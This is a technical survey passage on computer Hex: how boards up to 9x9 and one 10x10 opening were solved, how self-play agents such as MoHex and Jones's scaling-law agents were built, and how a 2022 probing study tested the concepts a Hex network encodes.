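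Every opening on the short diagonal wins for Black, and every opening on the top or bottom row loses except the two at the ends of that diagonal. Hayward and colleagues found the same two patterns on the smaller boards but could not prove either one in general. At the time, nobody had identified an opening that wins on arbitrarily large boards. Beck had also proved that the two cells beside the sharp corners, on the first player's own sides, are losing openings on every board of size 3×3 or larger. Apart from the corners themselves, no other openings were known to lose on all such boards.

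### How much work it took

The 49 solutions took about 615 hours, or nearly 26 days, on one computer with an AMD Athlon 1800+ processor. The search trees published in the 2004 paper contain 14.2 million nodes in total. The solver examined only about six positions a second because it ran H-search at each one.

The opening at f1 took 89 nodes and about a minute to solve, while g4 took 2,564,080 nodes and about 110 hours. The 14 openings in columns a and g, next to White's sides, account for 88% of all nodes. A stone there probably gives Black little help in building a chain, so the solver has to search deeper before H-search can finish the proof.

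These node counts depend on chance in the order the solver tried moves, as well as on the difficulty of the position. The openings f1 and b7 are equivalent by symmetry and must have the same outcome, but the solver tried moves in a different order for each, and b7 required 1,196 nodes, more than 13 times as many as f1.

The University of Alberta page also offers downloads of the proof trees and a program for viewing them. The file for f2 is 1,007 bytes and the one for g4 is about 20 megabytes. Each tree gives the winner a reply to every move in the opponent's mustplay region, and the connections at the ends of the branches cover the rest.

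### What each technique contributed

Hayward and colleagues tested the triangle rules by switching them off on the 6×6 board. Their node counts for the 36 openings add up as follows:

| Version of the solver | Total nodes, 6×6 |
|---|---|
| With fill-in and domination | 8,959 |
| Without domination | 9,058 |
| Without fill-in or domination | 178,871 |

Domination saved about 1% of the nodes. Fill-in accounted for nearly all of the twentyfold difference between the first and last rows. Fill-in's effect can be much larger on 7×7, where the tree for b7 grew from 1,196 nodes to 824,796 without the two techniques, a factor of about 690.

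Henderson puts the speed-up from fill-in at tenfold across all the 7×7 openings. The 2004 paper gives no such total, because the version without fill-in was too slow to run on all of them. The exact factor is uncertain, but both sources report that this one pattern made a large difference. All three versions in the table used virtual connections, so the test doesn't show how much those contributed.

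*Solving 7x7 Hex with domination, fill-in, and virtual connections* (Hayward, Björnsson and colleagues, 2005) gave a fuller account in a journal. In 2007 Rasmussen, Maire and Hayward produced a faster solution. According to Henderson, their program stored connections that H-search cannot find, using a general form so that a connection proved in one position could also settle other positions.

Arneson, Hayward and Henderson (2010) report in *Solving Hex* that their 2009 solver took about ten minutes to solve all 49 openings on the 7×7 board, and its 2010 successor took 384 seconds. Faster computers account for part of the improvement over the original 615 hours, but the newer programs also recognised about 250 patterns of cells that they could fill in or ignore.

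## Solving 8×8 and 9×9 boards, 2009 to 2013, and what is solved now

The programs that solved the 7×7 board were far too slow for 8×8. Rune Rasmussen, who wrote the faster 7×7 solver of 2007, estimated that it would take nine years to solve every 8×8 opening. *Solving 8×8 Hex* (Henderson, Arneson and Hayward, 2009) describes a program that solved them all in 301 hours on a desktop computer. It kept the 7×7 solver's depth-first search, H-search and mustplay region, and added better ways to discard moves and reuse proofs.

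### Dead regions of any size

A local pattern can only detect dead cells that fit inside it, so the 8×8 solver also treats the board as a graph for each player. In White's graph, the points are the empty cells, and a line joins two of them if they touch each other or the same group of white stones. The empty cells around a white group therefore form a clique, meaning that each is joined to all the others. If removing a clique cuts a cell off from both of White's sides, the cell is dead, because a White chain that enters the cut-off region through one cell of the clique and leaves through another could go directly from the first to the second.

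For example, suppose White has a stone at c4, Black has stones at e3, f3, f4, e5 and d5, and the cells d4 and e4 between them are empty. The only ways out of this pocket are the empty cells d3 and c5. Both touch the white stone at c4, so White never needs to go through the pocket to link d3 and c5. This makes d4 and e4 dead for White. A cell that is dead for one player is dead for the other, so the solver can fill both cells with either colour. The same check works on much larger pockets.

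### Splitting the board

A chain that runs across the whole board divides it into two independent games. This rarely happens in play, but Henderson and colleagues found a more common case that depends on a bridge between stones of opposite colours.

Suppose Black has a stone at d4, White has one at e5, and the two cells between them, e4 and d5, are empty. The solver can treat e4 and d5 as if they did not touch, because if Black takes both, the stone at d4 connects them anyway, and if White takes both, the stone at e5 does.

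Suppose Black has a row of stones from b4 to f4 on a 7×7 board. White's left side acts as a long white stone, so b4 forms a bridge of this kind with it through a4 and a5. At the other end, f4 forms one with White's right side through g3 and g4. Once the solver ignores those two contacts, the row separates the top of the board from the bottom. Black wins exactly when the row connects to the top side in one part and to the bottom side in the other. Black needs a virtual connection in both parts if White moves next, but a virtual connection in one and a semi-connection in the other are enough if Black moves next. The solver can search each part separately, without considering the ways play could alternate between them.

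Four chains can also enclose a region if their colours alternate and each one touches the next or forms an opposite-colour bridge with it. If Black can connect the two black chains inside the region even when White moves first, the solver fills the whole region with black stones.

All that matters to the rest of the board about a region like this is whether the two black chains end up joined. Either Black can join them even when moving second, or White can keep them apart even when moving second, or the result depends on who moves first. In 2025, Demer and Selinger classified more complicated regions, which have three chains of each colour around them. When such a three-terminal region is full, Black's chains may be all separate, all joined, or joined in any one of three pairs. Which pair Black would prefer depends on the rest of the board, so the region alone may not be enough to choose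 a move.

### Smaller carriers and reused proofs

The 8×8 solver tries to shrink the carrier of each proof, because smaller carriers rule out more moves. It gives every cell outside the carrier to the loser, then looks for cells inside the carrier that have become dead or that the loser has captured. These cells can be removed from the carrier because the winner's strategy still works without them.

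If Black opens at b2 on the 3×3 board and a search returns the carrier {a1, b1, c1, a3, b3}, the solver gives the other three empty cells, a2, c2 and c3, to White. Then a1 touches only one empty cell, b1, which already touches Black's top side, so a1 is dead. The carrier shrinks to {b1, c1, a3, b3}, the same four cells that H-search finds.

Players can reach the same position through different orders of moves, so solvers keep results in a transposition table and look them up when a position recurs. Henderson and colleagues also store results for positions that the program has never visited. If Black wins using a certain carrier, White's stones could be anywhere outside it without changing the result. For example, if there are two white stones and six empty cells outside the carrier, the stones could occupy any two of those eight cells, so one proof settles 28 positions.

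Exchanging the players produces more solved positions. Suppose White wins a position with two black stones, one white stone and White to move. Reflecting the board and swapping the colours gives a position with one black stone, two white stones and Black to move, which Black wins. This position cannot occur in a game that Black started, because the players would have equal numbers of stones on Black's turn. Removing one of the white stones makes it possible, and Black still wins because losing a stone cannot help White.

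A single proof can produce thousands of entries this way, and generating them takes time. On the 8×8 board, the solver generates them only for positions with at most five stones.

### All 64 openings

The program examined 106,448,370 positions to solve the 8×8 board, not counting those at the ends of branches. The researchers chose the order of the openings by hand so that early proofs would help with later ones. Rotational symmetry alone would have left 32 openings to search, but the program had to search only 23 and looked up the other 41 in its stored results.

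The quickest search, for g2, took 96 seconds. The slowest, for a7, took 95.6 hours, nearly a third of the total time. As on the 7×7 board, openings next to White's sides required the most searching. Those in columns a and h account for about 92% of the positions.

Henderson and colleagues tested the program's features by solving all the 7×7 openings with one feature switched off at a time. The table shows the factor by which the time and the number of positions grew without each feature.

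| Feature removed | Time | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering moves by mustplay size | 6.56 | 25.50 |
| Rotation and deduced positions | 2.17 | 2.22 |
| Splitting and enclosed regions | 1.29 | 1.51 |
| Transposition table | 1.28 | 1.40 |
| Inferior-cell patterns and deductions | 1.12 | 1.13 |
| Precomputed connections to the sides | 1.11 | 1.26 |
| Shrinking carriers | 0.98 | 1.01 |

Move ordering made by far the largest difference, and the 7×7 solver already had it. Among the new techniques, reusing proofs helped most, while shrinking carriers took slightly more time than it saved. The effect of each feature also depended on which others were in use. The inferior-cell techniques made the program a third slower on their own, but removing them from the full program slowed it by 12%. With every feature in the test switched off, solving the 7×7 board took just over 15 hours instead of ten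 minutes.

A test on 7×7 probably understates the value of these techniques on larger boards. The solver examined about 1,300 times as many positions on 8×8 as on 7×7, while the number of positions with at most half the cells filled is almost seven million times larger, rising from 1.5×10²⁰ to 1.0×10²⁷. The researchers suspect that the computation most features need grows only polynomially with board size, while the search they avoid grows exponentially.

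The researchers had no independent way to verify the program, so they relied on consistency checks. It gave the correct winner for all openings on smaller boards, including boards with unequal sides, and agreed with the main lines of two 8×8 openings that people had solved by hand. They also ran it during and after several hundred games over several months without detecting an error. These checks would probably expose a common bug but could miss a rare one.

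### Proof-number search

After two weeks, the 8×8 program had made no significant progress on either of the 9×9 openings that its developers expected to be easiest. The program used depth-first search, which explores one move until that move is solved, so a bad early choice can take a lot of time. Henderson replaced depth-first search with a form of proof-number search, a method that Victor Allis and colleagues had introduced for other games.

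Proof-number search continues wherever a proof currently seems to need the least work. It gives each position n two numbers:

- The proof number φ(n) is the smallest number of unsolved positions at the ends of branches that the search must settle to prove that the player to move wins.
- The disproof number δ(n) is the smallest number it must settle to prove that the player to move loses.

A new, unsolved position has φ = δ = 1. A proven win has φ = 0 and δ = ∞, and a proven loss has φ = ∞ and δ = 0. The numbers for any other position come from the positions c that one move leads to:

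φ(n) = min δ(c)

δ(n) = Σ φ(c)

φ and δ switch roles because the opponent moves next. One good move is enough to prove a win, so the search takes the smallest value among the moves, but proving a loss requires refuting every move, so it adds their values.

Suppose Black has two moves at a position R, leading to A and B. White has five possible replies at A and two at B, all unsolved. White needs only one winning reply, so φ is 1 at both positions. Proving that White loses means refuting every reply, so δ(A) = 5 and δ(B) = 2. Therefore φ(R) = min(5, 2) = 2 and δ(R) = 1 + 1 = 2.

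The search goes to B, the child with the smaller disproof number. The table shows how the numbers change from there, with φ before δ in each cell.

| What the search has found | A | B | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1, 5 | 1, 2 | 2, 2 |
| White's first reply at B loses | 1, 5 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Both replies at B lose | 1, 5 | ∞, 0 | 0, ∞ |
| The first reply loses but the second wins | 1, 5 | 0, ∞ | 5, 1 |

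In the third row, Black has won without the search settling any of the replies at A. In the last row, B has failed and the search turns to A, where five replies remain.

This suits Hex because a small mustplay region gives the opponent few replies, and therefore a small disproof number. But the original algorithm keeps the whole search tree in memory, which is impossible for a large problem. Ayumu Nagai's depth-first version uses a table of fixed size instead. It searches one branch until the numbers reach a threshold. At the start of the example, it would stay at B until δ(B) reached 6, one more than δ(A), and then return to R. The table can overwrite old results, so the search sometimes repeats work.

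### Focusing on the better moves

One of the three problems with proof-number search in Hex is that it jumps between distant parts of the tree. A depth-first search usually moves between positions that differ by one stone, so it can update its list of connections. Proof-number search has to rebuild the list by running H-search from scratch, which takes about twice as long.

It also tends to prefer some bad moves. A weak stone near the edge can let the solver fill in many cells, which leaves fewer replies to consider and makes the move look easy to prove. Early in the game, when H-search has found no winning semi-connections, almost every move leaves the opponent with about the same number of replies. The numbers therefore give little guidance, and the search spreads across the 50 to 100 moves available on a large board.

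Henderson's focused version first ranks the moves with an evaluation function and then considers only the best of them. The number it considers is

limit = b + ⌈f × m⌉

where m is the number of moves that the search has not yet shown to lose, b and f are constants, and the brackets mean rounding up.

With b = 1, f = 0.5 and six moves, the search starts with the top four. If the third move loses, five remain and the limit is still four, so the search adds the fifth. If the fifth then loses, the limit falls to three and the search adds no move. If the second now wins, the search has solved the position without considering the sixth. The limit cannot produce a false proof, because the search would have reached the sixth move if all the others had lost.

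On puzzles on boards from 8×8 to 10×10, the best setting took 55.6% as long as the ordinary depth-first version. The gain depends on how the moves are ranked. When Henderson ranked them at random on the 7×7 board, narrowing the search generally made it slower, because the search had to prove that more moves lose before it could try a winning one. *Focused Depth-first Proof Number Search using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gao, Müller and Hayward, 2017) also calls the method fragile to its move ordering and proposes a version that uses neural networks.

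### From 8×8 to 9×9

By 2010, the new solver could solve all the 8×8 openings in 112,121 seconds, about 31 hours. The earlier program had taken nearly ten times as long on the same model of computer. The new solver also solved 55 of the 81 openings on the 9×9 board, each in 1 to 25 days. Arneson and colleagues reported 53 solved 9×9 openings in a talk that September.

Part of the improvement came from letting H-search combine some connections with overlapping carriers, which the original AND-rule forbids. If the shared cells are a captured set, Black can answer an intrusion there with a single move that preserves both connections. On the 8×8 board, the solver took 1.75 times as long without this change.

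Henderson measured the effect of this and other features on all 7×7 openings and on one 9×9 opening. The table gives the solving time without each feature as a percentage of the full program's time, using his corrected figures for 9×9.

| Feature removed | All 7×7 openings | One 9×9 opening |
|---|---|---|
| Focusing on the better moves | 141% | 214% |
| Filling enclosed regions | 111% | 209% |
| Edge templates in H-search | 156% | 186% |
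| Overlaps on captured cells | 104% | 142% |
| Strategy-stealing check | 99% | 94% |

Most features helped more on the larger board, which supports the earlier suspicion that the 7×7 results understated their value. However, one 9×9 opening is a small sample.

The strategy-stealing check finds moves that create a position that stays the same when the board is reflected and the colours are swapped. By Nash's argument, the next player wins such a position, so the solver can reject the move immediately. The check slightly slowed the solver in both of Henderson's tests, but Arneson and colleagues found that solving the 8×8 board took 5% longer without it.

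### Many threads working on one proof

Henderson estimated that his solver would take about ten years to finish the 9×9 board. In *solving 10x10 hex*, Pawlewicz and Hayward (2013) divided the search among up to 24 parallel threads on one machine, with a shared transposition table. They also used the early version of Pawlewicz's faster connection engine.

If every thread continued from the position that needed the least work, they would all choose the same one. When a thread starts work on a position, the program temporarily treats that position as won or lost. This changes the proof and disproof numbers above it, so other threads search elsewhere.

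Each thread works up to a fixed limit before choosing again. If the limit is too high, threads waste time on positions that other threads' results have made irrelevant. If it is too low, they spend too much time coordinating. When the table has no free space nearby for a new result, the program overwrites the entry that took the least work to compute.

On a test set of hard 8×8 openings and 11×11 positions, 16 threads were 11.8 times as fast as one. The computer Hex research group at Alberta dates the completion of the 9×9 board to April 2012. Pawlewicz and Hayward list the following openings, with the number of threads and the time each took:

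| Opening | Threads | Days | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| a2 | 8, then 24 | 68.4 | Black |
| a3 | 8 | 80.4 | White |
| a4 | 8 | 33.6 | Black |
| a5 | 8 | 65.2 | Black |
| a6 | 24 | 110.6 | Black |
| a7 | 24 | 4.4 | White |
| a8 | 24 | 6.6 | Black |
| b2 | 8 | 53.6 | Black |
| b4 | 8 | 30.0 | Black |
| b6 | 8 | 1.9 | Black |
| b7 | 8 | 4.7 | Black |
| c2 | 24 | 1.4 | Black |
| i1 | 24 | 6.0 | Black |

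A half-turn of the board pairs each of these 13 openings with another, so they account for exactly the 26 that Henderson had left unsolved. The difficulty of an opening seems hard to predict. Henderson had expected a6, a8 and a9 to be the hardest, at around 1,000 days each on his solver, but a6 took about 2,650 thread-days, while a8 took only 160 and i1, which is equivalent to a9, took 145.

### The 10×10 board

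In March 2013, the parallel solver proved that Black wins after opening at f5, one of the two central cells on the short diagonal of the 10×10 board. The proof took nearly 64 days on 24 threads. By symmetry, opening at e6 also wins.

Fabiano and Hayward, writing several years later, report four known winning openings on 10×10 but do not specify whether rotated openings count separately. The Alberta group's news page, last updated in January 2022, lists only the 2013 result for this board. Either way, published results cover a small fraction of the 100 openings on 10×10, and 9×9 is the largest board for which the winner of every opening has been published.

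Pawlewicz and Hayward also compare how often the program had to call the solver function to prove the centre opening on each board:

| Board | Solver calls for the centre opening |
|---|---|
| 6×6 | 2 |
| 7×7 | 68 |
| 8×8 | 19,554 |
| 9×9 | 912,352 |
| 10×10 | 5,821,097,789 |

The number grew by a factor of 47 from 8×8 to 9×9 and by a factor of more than 6,000 from 9×9 to 10×10. With growth this uneven, the researchers filled the 11×11 entry with question marks.

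Adding more computers has brought limited gains. Liang, Wei and Wu (2015), in the *ICGA Journal*, spread the search over six machines with 24 cores each. On five test openings, their solver was only 1.6 to 2.6 times as fast as the earlier parallel solver on one such machine.

Better pruning has also become harder to find. Fabiano and Hayward tried their new patterns on four 8×8 openings. On three of them, their preferred settings cut the positions searched by 5%, from 640,392 to 608,177. The fourth, d4, was a poor test because White's best reply leaves Black two winning moves, one of which takes nearly four times as many positions to prove as the other. Matching the new patterns took almost as much time as the smaller search saved.

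### What a solved board provides

The 9×9 board is solved in the sense that a program has proved the winner after each of the 81 opening moves. No table contains every position, because even those with at most half the board full number about 2.7×10³⁴, far too many to store.

Henderson and colleagues published a database of 8×8 positions that their program had solved, but it includes only positions with at most five stones. A player who reaches a position outside the database has to run the solver again. The proof-number solver may not keep a complete strategy either, because its table overwrites old results as it fills up.

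The strategy-stealing check leaves another gap because it proves who wins a symmetrical position without finding any winning moves. Henderson notes that a solver using it therefore solves the starting position only ultra-weakly, although a later search could find the missing strategies.

For any other position, such as one from a self-play agent's game, researchers run the solver again. The solving time depends heavily on how full the board is. Arneson and colleagues estimated in 2010 that one thread with about a minute per move could solve many 11×11 positions by move 35 and most by move 45, although nobody had solved any 11×11 opening.

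## Self-play Hex agents up to 2021

A solver can spend weeks proving who wins after one opening, but a tournament program has only minutes for a whole game, so Hex-playing programs combine proofs with estimates. Between 2008 and 2021, researchers replaced more and more of the hand-written knowledge behind those estimates with knowledge the programs learned.

### MoHex and its programmed connections

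MoHex, the University of Alberta's player, first competed in 2008. It uses MCTS without a neural network and evaluates positions by playing random moves until one side wins. The moves are random except that a player saves a bridge when the opponent intrudes on it. *MoHex 2.0* (Huang, Arneson and colleagues, 2013) reports that this rule added about 100 Elo, while doubling the number of simulations added only 36. A lead of 400 Elo means odds of ten to one.

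The rest of MoHex's Hex knowledge comes from the methods solvers use. When the search has visited a position often enough, the program looks for virtual connections and inferior cells there and discards moves it can prove useless. At the 2015 Computer Olympiad, it did this after 256 visits, according to *Mohex Wins 2015 Hex 11×11 and Hex 13×13 Tournaments*.

Huang and colleagues attribute MoHex's early success more to this connection engine than to its tree search. Three rival MCTS programs reached winning positions against MoHex at the Olympiads, then played outside the mustplay region and lost. Random simulations are also poor at judging a board that has split into separate parts. If Black has to connect in two parts and random play succeeds 60% of the time in each, Black wins only about 36% of simulations, even if Black can guarantee both connections.

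MoHex 2.0 added patterns learned from about 35,000 games by people and computers. Each local arrangement of stones received a weight based on how readily the players moved there. Many of the patterns with the highest weights were versions of saving a bridge, the rule that programmers had already written by hand. MoHex 2.0 kept the connection engine, and the inferior-cell rules overrode the learned weight of any move they proved bad. On the 11×11 board, MoHex 2.0 won 81% of its games against the 2011 version.

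### NeuroHex, Expert Iteration and the three-head network

In *NeuroHex*, Young, Vasan and Hayward (2016) trained a neural network to play on the 13×13 board without search. The network has ten convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters around every cell, and a final layer that gives a value for each move. It first learned to copy an electrical evaluation like Hexy's, using positions from 10,000 games by the program Wolve, and then played against itself for about two weeks.

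During self-play, the network learned by Q-learning, which adjusts the value Q of a move a in position s towards

r − max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the position after the move, a′ ranges over the opponent's replies, and r is 1 if the move wins the game and 0 otherwise. A move is therefore worth the opposite of the opponent's best reply. In principle this method aims at the exact outcome, unlike the training of AlphaZero's value head.

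NeuroHex was still far from exact values. Against MoHex at one second a move, it won 20.4% of its games as first player and 2.1% as second. It was programmed with the rules of the game, the starting positions, hexagonal filters, and inputs that marked which stones were already connected to a side.

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, combined a network with search on the 9×9 board. Their method, Expert Iteration, uses much the same training loop as AlphaZero, but they developed it independently of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor.

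The network learned from the share of search visits each move received. This made it about 50 Elo stronger than a network trained only on the search's final choice, although both predicted that choice about equally well. When the search narrowly picks one good move over another, the network learns from the visit shares that both are good.

Expert Iteration had no programmed virtual connections or inferior-cell rules, but it kept random simulations and used the same kind of input as NeuroHex. It won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0 when both used 10,000 simulations a move, and 59.3% when MoHex used 100,000.

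Gao (2020), in *Search and Learning Algorithms for Two-Player Games*, changed the network to make the search more efficient. An AlphaZero-style search runs the network on every new position it reaches to get a value to pass back up the tree. Gao's network has a third output, or head, which estimates the value of each possible move. When the search reaches a new position, it can use the estimate made one move earlier, and run the network on that position only if it returns there often enough.

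Gao built his networks into versions of MoHex. The networks learned move probabilities and values, while the tree search was still programmed by hand. His programs won the Hex gold medals at the Computer Olympiad in 2017 and 2018. The three-head network was part of his preparation for the 2018 tournament.

### A network that starts without the shape of the board

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 to study how the computation needed for strong play grows with board size. He removed nearly all the remaining Hex knowledge, giving the agents only the rules and a search of 64 nodes per move.

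Jones's networks are fully connected, so every neuron in the first layer receives input from every cell. A convolutional network has the neighbourhood of each cell built in, and a filter that detects a bridge in one place can detect it elsewhere. Jones's networks have to learn which cells touch from the results of games, and nothing in their design makes them treat a bridge at d4 like one at f6.

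The networks are also small. Jones found that two layers of 512 neurons, plus an input and an output layer, were enough to match MoHex on the 9×9 board. This network has about 500,000 parameters, compared with roughly 20 million in ELF OpenGo, an open-source version of AlphaZero for Go. Because the networks ran fast, he could run about 32,000 games at once on one graphics card. The fastest 9×9 agent took about three hours to train, and all the training runs together took about 500 hours of graphics-card time.

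Without the swap rule, Black can always play the strongest opening it knows, so the agents probably had little practice with the weak openings that take solvers longest to solve.

During each run, Jones saved snapshots of the network, up to 21 for a run that reached the compute limit, and spaced them so that the computation used grew by a constant factor from one to the next. A snapshot halfway through the sequence has therefore had much less than half of the training.

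### The compute and board-size law

Jones collected 2,800 snapshots and rated them by playing 1,024 games between each pair, with each agent taking Black in half of them. He set the Elo scale so that MoHex, which he treated as a perfect player, was rated zero. For each board size, he took the best rating any agent had reached with a given amount of training.

On every board, this best rating stays flat at the level of random play, rises steadily, and levels off near zero. For an N×N board and a training run of C arithmetic operations, Jones fitted the rising part as

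Elo = 510·log₁₀C − 430·N − 4400

The rating cannot fall below the level of random play, 570 − 270·N, or rise above zero.

The formula reaches zero at about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations on the 8×8 board and 1.6 × 10¹⁶ on the 9×9 board, so one extra row and column multiplies the computation needed by about seven. On any one board, ten times as much training adds about 500 Elo until the agent approaches MoHex's level.

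Two other figures in Jones's text do not match his fit. He writes that with each increase in board size, the gap between random and perfect play grows by 500 Elo and the training needed to improve on random play grows fourfold. The fitted parameters give 270 Elo and a factor of about two. The smaller Elo figure is more plausible, because six steps of 500 Elo, from 3×3 to 9×9, would add 3,000 Elo, more than the total gap of about 2,000 he reports for 9×9.

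Jones also tested whether results on small boards predict those on larger ones. He fitted the formula using only boards up to a certain size and compared its predictions with the results on the larger boards. The error shrank roughly exponentially as he added board sizes, so small-board experiments that took little compute gave a good idea of what the 9×9 board would require.

He says that an agent with twice as much computation as its opponent wins about two thirds of the time. The same would happen if each player drew as many random numbers as it had units of computation and the highest number won. This suggested to him that an agent might have a pool of strategies that grows with its computation, although he says the match could be a coincidence. The match is only approximate, since the random-number game gives 400 Elo for each tenfold increase in computation and the agents gained 510.

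Jones had wondered whether performance would jump when an agent discovered some key idea, but the curves were smooth. Agents could still have learned a particular pattern suddenly. A jump in one skill could easily be hidden in these curves, because Elo reflects all the skills that decide games and each curve shows the best of many training runs.

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found a relation between computation and strength in Connect Four and Pentago similar to the one in Hex, and that strength also grew predictably with network size.

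### Trading training for search

An agent can also play better by searching more before each move. Jones took snapshots of 9×9 agents and varied the search from a single node, which uses the network almost alone, to 512 nodes. He summarised the results as

log₁₀(search) = −1.2·log₁₀(training) + 0.004·Elo + 29

where both quantities count arithmetic operations. If the rating stays the same, ten times as much training reduces the search needed by a factor of about 15. If the training stays the same, ten times as much search adds about 250 Elo. The trade stops when the search is down to one node.

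This surprised Jones, who had expected computation during a game to be much cheaper than computation during training. His explanation is that a search has to improve the choice in only one position, while training has to improve the network across all positions.

An agent's rating measures its network and search together, so it is harder to infer from the rating what the network knows. A weak network with a large search can play as well as a strong network with a small search.

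### What "perfect play" means

Jones states that MoHex can play perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and his zero rating depends on this claim. The solver built from the same code has proved the winner of every 9×9 opening. But MoHex itself normally chooses moves by MCTS, which only estimates the best move. It is certain to play perfectly only where it has a proof from its connection engine or from a solver running alongside it. Jones gives no time limit for MoHex and does not say whether he ran the solver.

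Expert Iteration won 59.3% of its 162 games against MoHex on the 9×9 board. Each program played Black once after every possible opening, so each had the winning side in 81 games, and a perfect player would have won at least that many. MoHex won 66, so it lost at least 15 games from winning positions.

MoHex was using only MCTS in that match. Anthony and colleagues also tested MoHex with the solver on and four seconds a move, and it still won only 44.4% of the games. If the format was the same, it again lost from some winning positions.

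This shows that a program called MoHex could lose from winning positions on a board that its developers had solved. It does not establish how well MoHex played against Jones's agents, because Jones cites a version of the code from February 2020, while Anthony and colleagues used the older MoHex 1.0.

Jones supports his claim that the agents play perfectly with a match of 128 games on each board size, in which his best agents won about half. Two perfect players would split their games evenly, because whichever played Black would always win, but so would two equally strong players who both make mistakes.

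His standard for training time is looser still. The three hours he gives for the 9×9 board is the time to reach −50 Elo, which he describes as almost equal to perfect play. A player with that rating would win about 43% of its games against a perfect opponent. All of those wins would have to come as Black, so it would win about 86% of the games it starts from a winning position.

### The four agents and their losses as Black

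Lovering and colleagues studied four of Jones's 9×9 agents and used the first one below for their main results. The agents' names are shortened from the labels on Jones's training runs.

| Agent | Layers | Neurons per layer | Search nodes per move | Win rate as Black against MoHex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grubby | 8 | 512 | 64 | 0.922 |
| recent | 8 | 256 | 64 | 0.77 |
| baggy | 4 | 512 | 64 | 0.922 |
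| vital | 2 | 1,024 | 64 | 0.922 |

Black starts every game in a winning position, by the strategy-stealing argument, and can lose only by making a mistake. Although these rates look high, each loss as Black therefore proves that the agent made at least one losing move, regardless of MoHex's strength.

So the agents grubby, baggy and vital made a losing move in at least 7.8% of their games as Black, and the agent recent did so in at least 23%. The true shares could be higher, because an agent could have made a losing move and still won if MoHex failed to exploit it.

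This test would be incomplete even if MoHex never lost a winning position. White begins in a lost position, so every White move loses against perfect play, but some moves are hard for Black to answer and others lose quickly. The number of mistakes an agent makes as Black therefore depends on how well its opponent plays lost positions.

The samples were probably small. Lovering and colleagues do not give the number of games, but winning 59 of 64 would give a score of 0.922, and 64 is half of Jones's 128. On that assumption, each of the three agents lost five games, which makes their identical rates less surprising, and Recent would have lost 15. Recent may not have been the weakest player despite its poor result against MoHex, because its Elo, which also counts games against other agents, was the second best of the four.

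It is also impossible to tell from a loss alone which move was wrong or what caused the mistake. The value head's estimate for a position may have been wrong, or 64 nodes may have been too few to find the right reply. Jones used the same search settings for evaluation as for training, including the random noise that AlphaZero-style programs add so that the search tries unlikely moves. If the noise was active in these games, it could have caused some of the mistakes. Finding the losing move would require running a solver on the game's positions. Researchers later compared other agents' play with solver results in this way.

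## Which concepts a Hex network encodes, and in which layers: the 2022 study

Lovering and colleagues trained linear probes on the four 9×9 agents to find out which Hex patterns their networks had learned to recognise. The main results come from grubby, the agent with the highest Elo rating.

The probes could detect familiar Hex patterns in the network's activations. Patterns that would win the game at once were easiest to detect in the final layers, while those with no connection to the board's edges were easiest to detect in the middle layers.

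### Nine concepts in four groups

Lovering and colleagues define a concept as a useful template that generalises across board configurations. They chose nine concepts from two online guides for players, one of them Seymour's. The last column of the table lists the versions that appear in their probing results.

| Group | Concept | Consequence | Versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Bridge | Two stones can connect | Long-term, short-term |
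| Internal | Crescent | Four stones can connect | Long-term, short-term |
| Internal | Trapezoid | Four stones can connect | Long-term, short-term |
| Internal | Span | Four stones can connect | Long-term, short-term |
| Edge | Edge template | A stone can reach a side | Short-term |
| Ladder | Bottleneck | The defender stops the attacker | Short-term |
| Ladder | Escape | The attacker breaks through | Short-term |
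| Negative | Dead cell | Its colour cannot change who wins | Long-term |
| Negative | Captured cell | It is as good as filled by one player | Long-term |

The edge concept covers two templates, one for a stone on the second row and one for a stone on the third. The researchers call the internal, edge and ladder concepts positive because these concepts favour the player who owns them. The negative concepts mark cells that neither player should fill.

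Dead cells, which cannot affect the winner, are hard to identify in general, so the study uses a few local templates, such as the useless triangle. Its results for dead cells apply only to those shapes.

A concept is short-term if using it is enough to win. Suppose Black has stones at d4 and e5, which form a bridge through the empty cells e4 and d5. If black chains already connect d4 to the top and e5 to the bottom, Black wins immediately by playing either cell. Without those chains, completing the bridge only gives Black a group of three stones, so the bridge is long-term.

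### How the researchers made the boards

The researchers generated about 2,500 boards for each concept instead of taking positions from games. To make a positive example, they placed the template somewhere on an empty board and added enemy stones at random. The negative examples have the same overall statistics, but the template's stones are in random cells.

For example, a positive board might have black stones at d4 and e5 and white stones at b7 and g3. A negative board could have the same white stones but black ones at c8 and h2, so a probe cannot distinguish the two boards by counting stones.

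These are long-term boards. To make the short-term version, the researchers connected the template to the edges.

Self-play games would be an awkward source of examples because both players make bridges so often that few positions after the opening would lack one. Generated boards provide clean comparisons, although some negative examples may contain the pattern by accident. On a 9×9 board, 176 of the 3,240 pairs of cells are a bridge apart, so about 5% of randomly placed pairs would form a bridge unless the program rejects them. The four-stone templates would appear by chance much less often.

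Lovering and colleagues also varied which colour owned the template, whether the opponent had already intruded on it and whose turn it was. They tried all the combinations, and only connecting the template to the edges significantly affected the results.

If White has already intruded on a black bridge and moves next, the connection is no longer safe, even though the two black stones still form the bridge pattern. Since intrusions and whose turn it was made little difference, the probes may have detected the arrangement of the stones rather than whether the connection still held.

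### The probes and the scrambled boards

The researchers trained a separate probe for each concept at each layer, using about 2,000 boards for training and 500 for testing. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds. Each layer of grubby has 512 neurons, so a probe on one layer had 512 learned weights and a constant. No probe used the outputs of the policy and value heads. They also trained probes on the raw board, which they call layer 0.

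Generated boards can contain clues unrelated to Hex. For example, if every bridge in the positive examples slants the same way as the one between d4 and e5, none can include the corners a9 or i1, because the other stone would be off the board. In the negative examples, black stones can be on any cell, so a black stone at a9 would show that the board is a negative example. A linear probe could learn this without any information about bridges.

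To measure the effect of such clues, the researchers scrambled the cells with a random mapping, which was the same for every board. If the mapping sends d4 to h7, a stone at d4 always appears at h7. They then trained control probes on the scrambled boards with the original labels. The clue from the corners remains, because a9 and i1 always move to the same two places. But the bridge's stones are usually no longer close together, so what the network has learned about neighbouring cells should help little.

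Selectivity is the probe's accuracy minus the control's accuracy. The numbers in this table are invented to show how it works:

| Concept and layer | Probe accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, layer 4 | 91% | 62% | 29 points |
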